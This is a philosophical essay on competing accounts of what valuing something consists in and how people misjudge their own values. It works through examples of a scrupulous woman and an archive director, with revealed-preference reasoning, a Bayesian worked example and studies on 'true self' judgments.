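On Lewis's definition, a person can be wrong about whether she values opera only by being wrong about whether she wants to want it. Thinking she enjoys opera when she doesn't is not a mistake about valuing it. But she might want people to admire her for loving opera and mistake this for wanting to love it. She could find out by asking herself whether she would still want to love it if nobody ever knew.

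### Policies for making plans

For Michael Bratman, valuing something takes a policy as well as a desire. By a policy he means an intention about a type of situation, such as never to work on Sundays. In the definition Jahn and Beck quote, a person values something when she wants it and has a certain policy about that desire. Her policy is to treat the desire as giving her an end that justifies what she does, in the deliberation that moves her to act.

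For example, a mother who wants to spend time with her children values that time if she has a policy of counting it as a good enough reason to turn down evening work. The unwilling addict wants the drug but has no such policy. A policy also lasts for months or years and makes a person's plans fit together, so it has a better claim to represent her than a passing desire about a desire.

The view that valuing requires a policy suits people who organise their lives deliberately, but it doesn't suit Huck Finn. He wants to protect Jim, but when he deliberates he refuses to count that desire as a justification, because he thinks protecting Jim is a sin. Afterwards he stops trying to work out what is right and decides to do whatever comes handiest at the time. On the policy view, Huck doesn't value Jim's freedom, though he has just risked hell for it. A defender of the view could credit him with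 a policy he hasn't noticed. But if his feelings and conduct are the only signs of that policy, saying he has it adds little to describing how he feels and acts.

People usually know what they intend, so this account leaves less room for error than the others do. The most likely error is to think that a policy is still in force. A man may have sincerely resolved ten years ago that his family would come first, but since then he has made an exception almost every week, each time for a reason that seemed special. He thinks the policy still holds because he remembers the resolution vividly and has never counted the exceptions.

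### Doris on cruelty that passes for honesty

Doris builds on Bratman but drops the assumption that people know what they are doing. He thinks a value is a desire that meets three conditions. It must move the person to act fairly reliably and with some force. She must accept it as helping to determine her plans. And she must be willing to use it to justify or defend them. She may not know that she has the desire or that she would be willing to defend it. Doris points out that people say things like "I suppose this must be what I really wanted."

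On this view, a smoker expresses his values when he resists a craving because he values his health, but not when he guiltily gives in. The man who says something hurtful out of cruelty, while believing he is just being honest, is also supposed to be expressing his values. Doris thinks we can hold him responsible because he did what mattered to him.

But it isn't clear that the man's cruelty meets the third condition. Most people who discovered that they had spoken in order to hurt someone wouldn't defend it. The definition allows for a person who would defend a desire and doesn't know it, but not for one who would refuse to defend it.

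Suppose a friend convinces the man that he wanted to hurt his sister. He might say, "Well, she had it coming." That would be some evidence that he was willing to defend the desire all along, in which case hurting her could be one of his values. Or he might be appalled and ring her to apologise. If he would still refuse to defend the desire after thinking calmly about it, then hurting her wasn't one of his values on Doris's definition, however often the desire moves him. Doris would then need another reason to hold him responsible.

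Dropping the third condition would make the cruel man's case easier but the smoker's harder, because smoking would then seem to be one of the smoker's values. His craving is strong and reliable, and he plans around it, buying a packet on the way home and leaving long meetings at eleven. Someone could answer that he plans around the craving without accepting it. But if accepting a desire means more than planning around it, it probably means something close to being willing to stand by it, and the appalled brother doesn't stand by his cruelty either. So a motive that a person would refuse to defend, even after seeing it clearly, can't be a value in Doris's sense.

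His first answer may not be reliable, because shame might stop him from defending to his sister what he would happily defend to a friend in a bar.

The official is hard to fit into this scheme. He cites duty when he defends staying in his post, but he stays mainly because he enjoys being in charge, which he would be ashamed to cite. On the question of his retirement, neither desire meets all three conditions. Duty meets them elsewhere, for example when he refuses favours to friends. If he ever defended his enjoyment of being in charge without shame, his desire for power might meet them too.

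Vargas doubts that the explanations people give of themselves have much to do with their values. People may only be telling stories that their culture accepts, to deflect concern. "I stay out of duty" is an acceptable story for the head of an archive. Doris's first condition partly guards against this by requiring that the desire also reliably move the person. But if Vargas is right, a person's readiness to defend a desire may depend on who is listening, and a value should be more stable than that.

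### Caring and the emotions

The accounts so far could be true of someone with hardly any feelings. Agnieszka Jaworska and Jeffrey Seidman give feelings a larger part. A person who cares about an archive is anxious when the pipes leak, relieved when the roof holds, angry with careless readers and sad when a letter is lost. These emotions are different, but they make sense together because they all depend on how things go for the archive.

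The person must also see the thing as important, unlike the son who is irritated by his father's humming. According to Zhang, Seidman thinks that someone who sees a thing as important is disposed to believe that relevant considerations about it are reasons for her to act. The archivist, for example, thinks a leak is a reason to get out of bed. The son may think the humming is a reason to leave the room, but he sees his own peace and quiet as important, not the humming.

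Kant describes a man who is hard to fit into accounts that base valuing on emotion. He is cold by temperament and indifferent to other people's suffering, but he helps them because he thinks it is his duty. Suppose he helps every week, gives up his holidays to do it and never feels much. These accounts could allow that he values duty rather than the people he helps, but only if he has feelings about duty. If he doesn't feel much about duty either, they imply that he values neither, which seems wrong given how much he gives up to help.

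On this account, people go wrong mainly by mistaking what their emotions are about. The woman feels dread, then guilt, then relief, and assumes that these feelings depend on how honest she has been with other people, when they may depend on how innocent she feels. The official's feelings seem to depend on both how the archive is doing and whether he stays in charge of it. He was desperate when the archive flooded, and he is angry when anyone mentions a successor, even when the archive is doing well.

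### Scheffler's combination

Samuel Scheffler combines several of these ideas. On his account, valuing something involves believing it good, having emotions about it, finding those emotions fitting, and treating facts about it as reasons to act. He objects that accounts based on a single belief or desire leave out emotional vulnerability. If a woman says she values a friendship but nothing that happened to the friend could upset her, we would suspect that she values something else, perhaps the social invitations she gets through the friend.

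Jahn and Beck point out that Scheffler says only that valuing "involves" these elements, which leaves open whether valuing consists of them or usually causes them. Scheffler also thinks that philosophers who explain believing something good in terms of finding one's emotions fitting could drop the first element and keep the other three.

An account that combines belief and emotion has to say how many elements of valuing a person can lack and whether some matter more than others. Kubala's Rafael, who denies that football is worthwhile, probably values it unless valuing something requires believing it is worthwhile. Kant's cold helper lacks the emotions rather than the belief.

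Someone who says she values a thing can be wrong about having any element on the list. The belief is the easiest to check, so people may check only that and assume they have the rest. The man who slept through the flood believes duty is good but lacks the other elements, and he would never find that out by asking himself only whether duty is good.

### Many ways of valuing

In *Valuings as Sentiments*, Rossi and Christine Tappolet object to all these accounts, including those based on caring and those that combine several states. They argue that to value something is to have a particular sentiment towards it, and that there are as many ways of valuing things as types of sentiment, so valuing isn't a single type of attitude.

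Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson also use "sentiment" for something more lasting than an emotion. According to Olson's (2023) review of their book, *Rational Sentimentalism*, they mean a disposition to respond with emotions such as amusement, disgust and fear. A person can have a sentiment in this sense while she is asleep.

This view fits how differently people value different things. A man may love his daughter, respect his old teacher, and be attached to a chipped mug. He would be heartbroken if his daughter moved away for good, but he doesn't need to see the teacher again, and respecting the mug would be odd. An account that treats all three as caring or wanting would have to explain these differences separately.

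It also allows for a kind of mistake that the other accounts hardly mention. Someone can be right that she values a thing but wrong about how she values it. A father may think he admires his son's independence when he is just fond of the boy. A curator who says she loves a painting may only be proud of owning it. She might discover this when she lends it to another museum and misses seeing the label with her name on it.

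Watson's example of the man raised to think divorce wicked is a problem for the view that valuing consists of having certain sentiments. The man's guilt seems to be a sentiment, in the sense of a lasting disposition to an emotion, but Watson denies that he values staying married. A defender of the view could reply that guilt isn't one of the sentiments that count as valuing. But the man might instead have a lingering reverence for marriage, and reverence is hard to exclude. If only sentiments that a person approves of count, the account is no longer about sentiments alone.

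### Living a certain way

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel sees no need to identify valuing with any one state. His motto in *A Dispositional Approach to Attitudes* (2012) is that "to have an attitude is, at root, to live a certain way". A woman who values her marriage is disposed to say so, but also to spend time ungrudgingly working through quarrels, to compromise her career, and to be alarmed if her husband seems to grow distant. She doesn't need to have all of these dispositions, just as an extravert doesn't have to enjoy every party, but she has to fit the pattern well enough.

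This makes it less important whether valuing is more like believing or more like wanting. *A Dispositionalist Approach to Desire and Valuing* gives the example of Ethan, a nineteen-year-old with an expensive new pickup truck who went to community college because he couldn't afford a four-year university. Suppose he generally lived this way. We could say he thought the truck more important than a four-year university, wanted it more, or valued it more, and we would be describing almost the same pattern each time.

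Jahn and Beck call accounts like this *surface accounts*. On a *layer account*, valuing something is a state of mind that represents it as valuable, and the pattern of conduct and feeling is only an effect of that state. The state could be a belief or a desire. Svavarsdóttir's idea of an attitude underlying a person's stable tendencies is close to a layer account.

Jahn and Beck illustrate the difference with Barak, who is a devoted partner to Abby for years, until he has trouble at work, loses touch with his friends and falls ill. He starts to forget what Abby needs and lacks the strength to sort out their quarrels. When they talk about it, he says he still values their partnership. Later he becomes severely depressed. Almost nothing in Abby's life moves him and he makes hardly any effort, but if asked, he would sincerely say that he still values their partnership.

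On a layer account, Barak may well still value the partnership, and what he says is good evidence that he does. On Jahn and Beck's surface account, he no longer does. It is unclear on a surface account whether he valued it when they had their talk, because he still had some of the dispositions then.

Telling a depressed man that he doesn't value his partner seems harsh. One reply is that illness hides his dispositions without removing them, just as a glass wrapped in a blanket is still fragile. The reply would be convincing if a drug brought back all his old warmth in a week. Schwitzgebel's view allows for it, since he thinks dispositions show only when other things are normal. For example, a person can be disposed to interpret her colleagues' remarks charitably but not do so when she is in a foul mood.

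Jahn and Beck use a stricter idea of dispositions, partly because the looser one makes it easy to excuse what someone does. The official can always point to something abnormal, such as a flood, a new building or an untrustworthy minister. We can learn little about him from one exception, but after ten years of exceptions, they are his normal behaviour.

Schwitzgebel also gives an example that counts against layer accounts. Suppose a future brain scanner finds the sentence "giraffes are born six feet tall" stored in Andi's head, but Andi would guess that a newborn giraffe is about three feet tall and would be astonished if a zookeeper corrected her. It would be strange to insist that she believes the sentence. Similarly, if a scan found "honesty is valuable" stored in the head of a cheerful swindler who never thought about honesty, we wouldn't conclude that he valued it. Barak's case is less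 extreme, since he still says he values the partnership and once lived accordingly.

On a surface account, valuing honesty consists in having certain dispositions. Someone who sincerely says "I value honesty" has one of them, the disposition to say so, but she is wrong if she lacks most of the others. On a layer account, she is wrong only if she lacks the underlying state, and her saying so is usually good evidence that she has it. Errors should therefore be more common if surface accounts are true.

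### What the woman and the official value

The ordinary versions of the two cases don't distinguish between these accounts very well, so we need a harder version. If the woman would correct her colleague even when it brought her no relief, minds when other people are deceived, and is just as honest when she is calm, then she values honesty on nearly any view.

Suppose, then, that she would take the sedative and leave the colleague misinformed. When she is calm, she tells convenient lies and doesn't mind. Her distress is only ever about being guilty, not about what other people end up believing. But she says, "I value honesty." She believes that honesty matters enormously, admires people who tell the truth even when it hurts them, wants to be someone who loves the truth, and has resolved to correct anything false.

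Suppose the official says he values duty, not power. He slept in the flooded building and refuses favours to friends even when nobody would know. He also badly wants to stay in charge and is upset by anything that threatens his position. He is ashamed whenever he notices this desire, wishes he didn't have it, and would never offer it as a reason.

| Account of valuing | What she values | "I value honesty" | What he values | "I value duty, not power" |
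|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly wanting it for its own sake | Being blameless | False | Duty and power | False |
| Wanting to want it | Honesty | True | Duty | True |
| Wanting it, with a policy in favour | Neither honesty nor being blameless | False | Duty | True |
| A desire one plans by and would defend | Not honesty; being blameless only if she would defend wanting it | False | Duty | True |
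| Caring about it | Being blameless | False | Duty and power | False |
| Belief, emotions and reasons combined | Honesty in part at most | Probably false | Duty | True |
| Having a sentiment towards it | Honesty, which she admires | True | Duty and power | False |
| Fitting a broad pattern | Honesty in some ways | No definite answer | Duty, and power in some ways | True of duty, no definite answer about power |

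The definitions disagree mostly because the woman approves of honesty but isn't moved by it, while the official strongly desires power but doesn't approve of it. If valuing requires only some kind of approval, as on Lewis's definition, both describe themselves correctly. If it requires only a strong desire, or emotions that depend on how the thing fares, both are wrong. Bratman and Doris require both a desire and some kind of approval, so on their definitions she is wrong and he is right.

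The sentiment account gives the reverse result, because the woman's admiration for honesty is a sentiment even if it never makes her more honest, and so is the official's attachment to his position, even if he is ashamed of it. The account would give a different result for the woman if admiring honesty in other people weren't a way of valuing it. The entry for caring is also less certain if we add Seidman's condition. The official acts as if every threat to his position were a reason to do something, but he believes he is protecting the archive.

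On every account, the official is right that he values duty. His colleagues can disagree with him about power and about why he stays, but they would have to ignore the flood and the refused favours to call his talk of duty empty. The woman's claim to value honesty is less secure because, as we described her, she has little besides her approval of it. Most people with scrupulosity may be different.

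This dispute may seem to be only about a word, since we can know that the woman approves of honesty and wants to be blameless without deciding which of these to call valuing. Jahn and Beck think the choice between surface and layer accounts depends partly on what we want the idea of valuing for. A psychologist who wants to explain behaviour may prefer a layer account, since an underlying state could cause it. Someone who wants to know how a person will treat her may prefer a surface account, and both could be right for their own purposes.

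But people can't always choose so freely about themselves. Jahn and Beck say one advantage of a surface account is that it encourages people to examine how they live before they say what they value. Suppose someone adopts the account for that reason, examines how he lives, and finds that he never examines himself. The account then implies that he doesn't value self-examination, so he has lost his reason for adopting it.

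### When there is no definite answer

The last row of the table allows for what Schwitzgebel calls *in-between* cases, in which it is neither quite right nor quite wrong to say that someone values a thing. One of his examples is a dieter in front of a chocolate cake who feels the urge to reach for it, but also looks away, tells his friends he isn't having any, and sincerely says he wants to resist. We could say the dieter has two conflicting desires. Or we could just describe the mixture, as we do with someone who is lively at work and silent at parties, without insisting that he is really an extravert or an introvert.

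Schwitzgebel (2008) describes a similar mixture in a man called Kaipeng. The Stoics have persuaded him that death is not bad, and he can recite the arguments, but he still trembles. We may know everything relevant about what he says, thinks and feels and still be unable to answer yes or no when asked whether he believes death is not bad, because there may be nothing more to discover.

Some philosophers who believe in underlying states think there is a definite answer in such cases. Jahn and Beck give the example of a teacher who says that girls can be as good at maths as boys, but always overestimates the boys. Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum would say that she has two conflicting beliefs, one that she uses when she discusses the subject and another that guides how she treats her pupils. The woman might similarly have one state that represents honesty as valuable and another that represents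 only her own innocence as valuable. This would explain why she talks one way and acts another, but it requires two separate systems in her mind, and Schwitzgebel doubts that the evidence supports them.

If a case really is in between, a person who says they value something isn't wrong in the way that someone making an ordinary mistake is. The man with the old school friend is wrong, because the only sign that he values the friendship is that he says he does. The woman in the harder version admires truthful people and wishes to be like them. "I value honesty" overstates her case, but "I don't value honesty" would leave out that admiration and that wish.

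She could still be wrong about the details. If she said she hated deceiving people even when she was calm, that would be false. She would also be wrong to think her case was clear. People in between are often wrong about something, but it may take a more specific question than "What do you value?" to find out what.

We can also easily confuse an in-between case with one where we don't know enough. The woman's husband may not know whether she would rather correct her colleague or take the sedative. If he found out that she would always send the correction, and that she never lied when she was calm, he would no longer have doubts. In an in-between case, he could know all such facts and still be unable to say yes or no.

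There is no exact number of dispositions at which someone starts to value a thing, and Schwitzgebel thinks the ones we emphasise may depend on our interests. A board looking for a new director cares mostly about whether the official will let go of his post, so his wish to be rid of his love of power won't reassure it much. His wife may care more about that wish, because she could help him with it.

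## How can anyone tell what a person values?

A board that doubts the official's word could ignore it and look at what he does. He has had three chances to retire and stayed each time, so presumably he values staying. People reason the same way about friends who say they want to get fit but never exercise. This approach simplifies in the opposite direction from treating values as beliefs, and it is attractive because anyone can check what a person does.

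### What choices reveal

Economists call their precise version of this idea *revealed preference*. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed to study consumers without guessing what went on in their minds. If a shopper buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded another, her choice reveals that she prefers the basket she bought. Samuelson mainly required that her choices be consistent, so she shouldn't buy the other basket on a day when she could still afford the one she chose before. If her choices are consistent enough, an economist can work out how she ranks the baskets and predict what she will buy when prices change, without asking her anything.

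This method works quite well for groceries. Researchers had people choose between rental homes a hundred times, then used a similar method to estimate how much each person cared about size, kitchens and traffic.

Amartya Sen argued that the same choice can come from very different concerns. In *Rational Fools* (1977), two boys find a large apple and a small one. The first boy invites the second to choose, and is annoyed when the second takes the large apple. The second boy asks which one the first would have taken. The first says the small one, so the second can't see why he is complaining. The first boy would have taken the small apple out of politeness, not because he liked it better.

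Sen distinguishes *sympathy* from *commitment*. If other people's torture makes you feel ill and you try to stop it, you act from sympathy. If it doesn't make you feel any worse but you try to stop it because you think it is wrong, you act from commitment. Someone who saw only your actions couldn't tell which motive you had.

An economist can reply that the polite boy prefers a small apple with good manners to a large one without them. That may be true, but we can infer it from his choice of apple only if we already know that he cares about manners.

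Choices also depend on beliefs, as Daniel Hausman argues in *Preference, Value, Choice, and Welfare* (2012). Romeo kills himself because he thinks Juliet is dead. He could have lived with her, but nobody would conclude that he preferred death to living with her.

The official's choice has the same problem. Suppose we score how well the archive does from 0 to 100. It will score 70 if he stays. If he leaves, it will score 90 under a good successor and 30 under a bad one, and he puts the probability of a bad one at *p*. Suppose also that being in charge is worth *k* points to him. He will stay if

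70 + *k* > 90(1 − *p*) + 30*p*, which simplifies to *k* > 20 − 60*p*.

If he thinks there is a 40 per cent chance of a bad successor, he will stay even if being in charge is worth nothing to him. If he thinks the chance is 10 per cent, he will stay only if being in charge is worth more than 14 points. Someone who sees only that he stays can't tell whether he is worried about his successor or enjoys being in charge. Asking him how likely a bad successor is would help, unless his wish to stay raised his estimate from 10 per cent to 40.

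People sometimes act while hardly comparing their options, so their choices don't always reveal their values. The scrupulous woman has spent hundreds of evenings on her messages that she could have spent with her daughter. If all choices revealed values, she would value the messages more than time with her daughter, and an addict would value his drug more than nearly everything else. Similarly, a man whose office moved in March may still drive to the old one in April out of habit, not because he values going there.

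Some economists accept all this and use "preference" to mean only the pattern in someone's choices. That definition is sensible for predicting sales, but it doesn't answer the board's question of what the official cares about.

### Comparing the evidence

Behaviour is still evidence of what people value, along with what they say and feel. Evidence is useful if we would expect it when a person values something and wouldn't expect it otherwise.

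It is easy to ask people what they value, and sometimes their statements are the only evidence. A family deciding whether a patient would want to stay on a ventilator, for example, may have only her past remarks to go on. Such statements are least useful about things that nearly everyone claims to value, such as honesty and duty. They are better evidence when they are awkward to make. A mother who admits that small children bore her is probably telling the truth, unless she is depressed or joking.

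Repeated sacrifices are often better evidence of what a person values. A nurse who gives up every other Saturday for ten years to run a children's chess club isn't acting on a whim or for convenience. But we may not know whether she does it for the chess, the children or a few hours away from home. Compulsions also lead people to make repeated sacrifices, so this evidence is especially misleading about the scrupulous woman.

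Emotions are harder to produce on demand. Guilt at breaking a promise suggests that a person minds breaking promises, but it can also be left over from a strict upbringing or come from fear of being found out. Relief shows that something was weighing on a person, but not what it was. A man who is relieved to miss a promotion may never have wanted it, or he may just be glad the waiting is over.

What people notice without trying can also show what they value. When the official walks into the reading room, he might notice a damp patch on the wall or that someone has taken his usual chair. But people also notice what they fear and what their work has trained them to see. A proofreader spots misprints on menus without caring about menus, and the woman notices every inexact word because inexact words alarm her.

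People who value something usually make plans for it. If the official wanted the archive to do well after his time, we would expect him to write down where everything is and how it works. But plans are easier to make than to carry out, and people often plan for the life they would like to be leading. Someone who is poor or ill may make no plans for things she values a great deal.

People's behavior is often most informative when the usual reward is missing, because this separates motives that normally go together. An anonymous donor, for example, gets no public credit. The board could offer the official an unpaid post as an adviser, with full access to the records and no authority over anyone. If he accepted eagerly, that would suggest that he cares about the archive.

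If he declined, the reason would be less clear. He might miss being in charge, or he might worry, as a dutiful man should, that having a former director in the building would undermine the new one. If he knows that the offer is a test, he may also accept it for a different reward, such as praise for stepping down gracefully.

These kinds of evidence mislead for different reasons, so agreement among several kinds is stronger evidence than a lot of one kind. For example, the board learns little more from ten speeches about duty than from one.

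### Putting numbers on the official

A calculation with invented figures shows why the speeches matter so little. Suppose the colleagues think the official stays either out of duty or out of ambition he has hidden from himself, and at first consider the two equally likely.

The official says that he stays out of duty. A dutiful man would say so with probability 0.95, and a self-deceived one with probability 0.90. By Bayes's theorem, the colleagues should multiply the odds of ambition against duty by the ratio of these probabilities:

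(0.50 ÷ 0.50) × (0.90 ÷ 0.95) ≈ 0.947

To turn odds into a probability, we divide the odds by one plus the odds. Here that gives 0.947 ÷ 1.947, or about 49 per cent. His word has lowered the probability of ambition by only about one percentage point, because both men would say almost the same thing.

Then a better-qualified successor applies, and he refuses to yield. A dutiful man would refuse with probability 0.10 and a self-deceived one with probability 0.70:

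0.947 × (0.70 ÷ 0.10) ≈ 6.63

The probability of ambition is now 6.63 ÷ 7.63, or about 87 per cent. We can imagine 10,000 such officials, half dutiful and half self-deceived. Of the 5,000 dutiful ones, 4,750 talk of duty, and 475 of those refuse to yield. Of the 5,000 self-deceived ones, 4,500 talk of duty, and 3,150 of those refuse to yield. So 3,625 officials talk of duty and refuse to yield, and 3,150 of them, or about 87 per cent, are self-deceived.

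The result depends heavily on the figures.

| What changes | Probability of ambition |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 87% |
| A dutiful man would refuse with probability 0.30 | 69% |
| Ambition starts at 20% instead of 50% | 62% |
| Both of these changes | 36% |
| The official yields to the successor | 24% |

The colleagues and the official would probably disagree most about the 0.10 chance that a dutiful man would refuse. He would hardly ever refuse if the successor was obviously better, but he might well do so if she was better only on paper and had once been careless with a medieval charter.

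Multiplying the ratios also assumes that the two observations are independent given each explanation. Among dutiful officials, for example, those who talk about duty must be just as likely to refuse as those who don't. This may not be quite true, since an official who has just turned away a good candidate has more reason to talk about duty.

The assumption matters more if he refuses twice. If his colleagues treated the refusals as independent, they would be 98 per cent sure that he was ambitious. But both refusals might come from the same cause, such as distrust of the minister who makes the appointment. Suppose a dutiful man who had refused once had a 60 per cent chance of refusing again, and a self-deceived man an 80 per cent chance. The second refusal would then raise the probability that he is ambitious only from 87 to 90 per cent.

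The colleagues also left out mixed motives, which is partly why they were so sure of ambition. Suppose they add a third explanation, that the official stays for both reasons, and assume such an official would talk of duty with probability 0.95 and refuse to yield with probability 0.35. If all three explanations start out equally likely, their final probabilities are about 60 per cent for ambition, 31 per cent for mixed motives and 9 per cent for duty alone.

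Even if the 87 per cent figure is correct, it is about why he stays. The chance that he values duty could still be higher than 13 per cent, because an ambitious man can value duty too.

### Diagnosis by conversation

Doris thinks we find out what people value much as doctors diagnose illness. One symptom on one afternoon could mean many things, so a doctor takes a history or keeps the patient in overnight. A single action may likewise reflect little more than the situation someone was in. But if thoughts, actions and explanations that fit a certain value keep recurring over the years, we can become confident that the person holds it. The pattern can be imperfect, as long as the value explains it better than a long run of coincidences would.

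Doris wants evidence that covers many occasions and supports conclusions about the person's state of mind, since people can act in line with a value by luck. For example, a man may keep every promise for a year only because nothing tempted him to break one.

Other people can often help, because they notice patterns that a person may miss from day to day. In Doris's examples, a friend points out that someone is often downcast after a day at his "dream job", and a former lover remarks that someone seems happier with a new partner.

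Suppose the official's wife tells him that he is cheerful in every crisis and gloomy whenever a month goes smoothly. He says he likes to be useful. She reminds him that he was also gloomy the week his deputy got the roof mended. He answers that the deputy had overspent, and she asks whether he would have minded if he had been the one who overspent. They may end up with a better description of him than either had at the start.

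People who work out an explanation together may also just settle on one they both accept. Doris himself says that such explanations mainly need to be accepted by the people they are talking to, rather than to be accurate, so Vargas suspects that they may be only socially acceptable stories. The official might tell the board that he stays because of duty, his brother-in-law that he is waiting for a better pension, and his grandson that he can't leave the secret tunnels.

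Doris is known for arguing that people's conduct varies too much with the situation to reveal traditional character traits. Vargas asks why the explanations people give, which also vary with the situation, should be a safer guide to their values. Vargas also wonders whether Doris thinks conversation partly creates a person's values from outside. If so, it is hard to see what makes those values the person's own.

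This is a serious objection to relying on conversation alone. But Doris also relies on what people do over time, which gives the official and his wife a way to check their story. If he mainly likes being the person everyone needs, he should be gloomy again the next time someone else solves a problem, even if the solution is within budget. That would be stronger evidence for the story than both of them finding it convincing. The check works only for stories that rule something out. "He is a devoted public servant" is hard to test because it fits almost anything he might do at the archive.

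Some people are also too ready to agree with what others say about them. Mark Alfano, in a commentary on Doris's book, warns that a bad listener can lead someone to accept an unflattering or even incoherent description of herself. If the scrupulous woman's husband angrily told her that she cared only about herself, she would probably believe him, but her agreement would not be evidence that he was right.

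### Seeing one's own values in other people

Observers also bring their own values to judgments about what someone else values. Joshua Knobe and Erica Roedder found this using stories about a man in conflict with himself, and *Beliefs About the True Self Explain Asymmetries Based on Moral Judgment* (Newman, De Freitas and Knobe, 2014) repeated the experiment with 54 students. Half read about Jim, who believes in racial equality but sometimes feels drawn towards discrimination, acts on that feeling, and wishes he didn't have it. The other half read the reverse, loosely based on Huckleberry Finn, in which Jim believes in discrimination but sometimes feels drawn towards equality and wishes he didn't.

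The students then rated how much they agreed that, despite his conscious beliefs, Jim actually valued the thing he felt drawn towards. On a scale from 1 (strong agreement) to 9 (strong disagreement), the average was 4.41 for equality and 6.63 for discrimination. Jim acts on a feeling he rejects in both stories, but the students were more willing to call that feeling one of his values when they presumably approved of it.

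They also tended to attribute the pull towards equality to Jim's "true self", the person he is deep down. The average ratings were 4.07 for equality and 5.63 for discrimination, while ratings of what Jim believed and felt hardly differed between the stories. Newman and colleagues conclude that people count a feeling as a value when they think it belongs to the true self, which they assume is good. The sample was small, and 4.41 is only just on the side of agreement, so the students were far from certain that Jim was good at heart.

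Observers approve of different things depending on their politics. In an earlier study by George Newman, Paul Bloom and Knobe, some participants read about a man who felt strong distaste for homosexuality but believed on reflection that it was acceptable. Others read about a man who wanted to sleep with men but believed on reflection that it was wrong. Liberals tended to say that the accepting belief was part of the man's true self and the condemning belief wasn't, and conservatives tended to say the opposite.

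Lee and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, repeated two other studies from the same paper with 803 Americans, several times as many as in the original studies. In one, participants read about people who had changed for the better or worse, for example in their drinking or in how they treated ethnic minorities. They said whether each change came from the person's true self, from a "surface self" learned from society, or from neither. On average, they attributed 2.72 of four good changes and 2.14 of four bad ones to the true self. In the story about alcoholism, 65 per cent attributed the change for the better to the true self, and 35 per cent attributed the change for the worse to it.

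The story about a boss was an exception. Only 44 per cent of people attributed the boss's improvement to the true self, while 59 per cent attributed the boss's decline to it. But in a separate rating, people judged the improved boss to be slightly truer to himself or herself now than the boss who had declined, so this exception may not mean much.

In the other study, some people moved towards liberal views, for example from sexism to equality, and others towards conservative ones, for example from atheism to religion. Participants rated on a nine-point scale how far the person's true self had emerged. The 414 liberals gave liberal changes an average of 6.11 and conservative changes 4.89. The 218 conservatives gave liberal changes 5.57 and conservative changes 6.63. The tendency to give higher ratings to changes towards one's own politics was much larger than in the original study.

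The tendency may also have influenced philosophers. In *Second-Order Desires Are Not What Matters*, Knobe (2024) discusses the familiar example of an addict who craves heroin and wishes she didn't. Most people say that the craving isn't part of her true self, and philosophers usually explain this by pointing out that she rejects it. Knobe then imagines a woman who is strongly averse to heroin but wishes she weren't, so that she could fit in with her friends. She rejects her aversion, yet people tend to think it belongs to her true self.

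To remove the influence of approval, Knobe describes a student who keeps reading about one subject late at night but thinks on reflection that she should study another. People tend to see her unreflective desire as the truer one. If Knobe is right, our reaction to the addict doesn't straightforwardly support the view that people value what they want to want. Readers who feel sure that Huck values Jim's freedom might also be less sure if Huck had felt drawn to something they disliked.

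Observers may have a good reason for reading people this way. Kauppinen (2006) argues in *Lovers of the Good* that we can't understand anyone without assuming that they are mostly reasonable and respond to what is good, so we fill in incomplete stories on that assumption. If a man raised as a racist keeps feeling drawn to treat people equally, he has probably met people of other races and seen that they matter. It is much harder to imagine what a believer in equality could have noticed that would make racism seem right. On this account, the word "values" refers only to facts about a person's psychology, and our approval just helps us guess those facts.

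This is a sensible way to begin with a stranger, but it can lead observers to opposite conclusions. Kauppinen discusses another of Knobe and Roedder's stories, about a woman named Susan. She was brought up religious and became an atheist at college. She now thinks sex before marriage is acceptable and wants to sleep with her fiancé, but she feels guilty about it and wishes she didn't. Members of a Mormon Bible study group tended to say that she valued waiting until marriage, while people in a Manhattan park tended not to.

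Kauppinen suggests that the Mormons saw Susan's guilt as deeply rooted and her new opinions as the influence of friends and professors, while the people in the park saw her guilt as left over from childhood. Both groups had read the same story, and each interpreted her charitably by its own standards. If there is a fact about whether Susan values waiting, at least one group was wrong.

Knobe and Roedder suggest instead that when people say someone values a thing, part of what they mean is that they themselves approve of it. If so, neither group has necessarily misread Susan's mind. But anyone who tells her what she really values would then be partly telling her what they approve of, and their approval is a poor basis for correcting her.

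The participants in these studies knew only a few sentences about each person, and a wife of thirty years has to guess far less. But people usually correct others about their values when the evidence is mixed, which is when their own opinions can influence their judgment more. A friend who admires strict honesty might tell the scrupulous woman that her scruples show who she really is, while a more easygoing friend might say she is really the person who laughs at dinner and exaggerates her stories. Both could point to real evidence, and neither would easily notice how much their own opinion of honesty affected which evidence they chose.

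The official's colleagues presumably approve of duty more than of ambition, so this tendency should make them think better of him. It doesn't easily explain their suspicion, though their wanting his job might. The official may also be biased in his own favor. When Lee and Feldman asked participants to rate how morally good the true self was, on a scale from 0 to 100, participants gave their own an average of 83 and the average person's 72.

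He and his colleagues could guard against some of this by agreeing, before anyone applies, on what would make a successor good enough. If a candidate then met every condition and he still refused to step down, he would find it much harder to explain his refusal as duty, and anyone would find it harder to claim that his colleagues had judged him by their own preferences. He might also find, when writing the conditions, that he couldn't think of any he would accept.
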